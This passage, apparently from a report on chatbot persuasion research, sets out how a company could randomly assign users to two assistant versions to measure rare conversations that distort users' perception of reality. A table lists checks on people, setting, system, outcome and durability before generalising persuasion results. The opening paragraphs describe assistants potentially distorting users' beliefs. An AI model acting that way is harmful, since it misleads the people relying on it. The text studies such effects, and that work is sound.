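Even logs this detailed can't show causation on their own. Someone whose relationship is failing may ask for more scripts and also make worse decisions, whatever the assistant says.

A company could solve this by randomly assigning users to two versions of its assistant and comparing the conversation logs. The large volume of conversations would make even rare problems measurable. For example, detecting a 10% drop in conversations with a severe potential to distort users' perception of reality, from 760 to 684 per million, takes about 2 million conversations per version, or more if many come from the same people. The comparison would show whether one version produces fewer risky conversations, but the company would have to ask users to find out whether they also end up with more accurate beliefs or fewer regrets.

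### Checks before generalising

The table lists what to check before applying an experimental result to everyday use.

| Check | Question to ask | Why it matters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Would the people who use the chatbot in practice react like the participants? | Only 1% to 2% of campaign texts led to conversations, and Meta users engaged less than Prolific users | Measure the effect among people recruited the way the campaign or product reaches them |
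| Setting | Do people have to pay attention, and what else do they hear? | Experts expected a video advertisement to keep anywhere from 1% to 60% of its experimental effect | Record exposure, include opposing messages and find out what the conversation replaces |
| System | Did the study test the product itself, with its memory, search and current model? | The same prompt helped some models persuade and hindered GPT-4.1 | Ask the same questions through the API and the product, over several turns, and repeat after updates |
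| Outcome | Did the study measure the decision in question? | Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that chatbots that changed more minds collected more signatures | Measure votes, purchases or other actions, or at least report attitudes as attitudes |
| Time | How much of the effect remains when people decide, and do repeated conversations add to it? | About a third of the American election effect remained after a month | Measure again near the decision and randomise the number of conversations |
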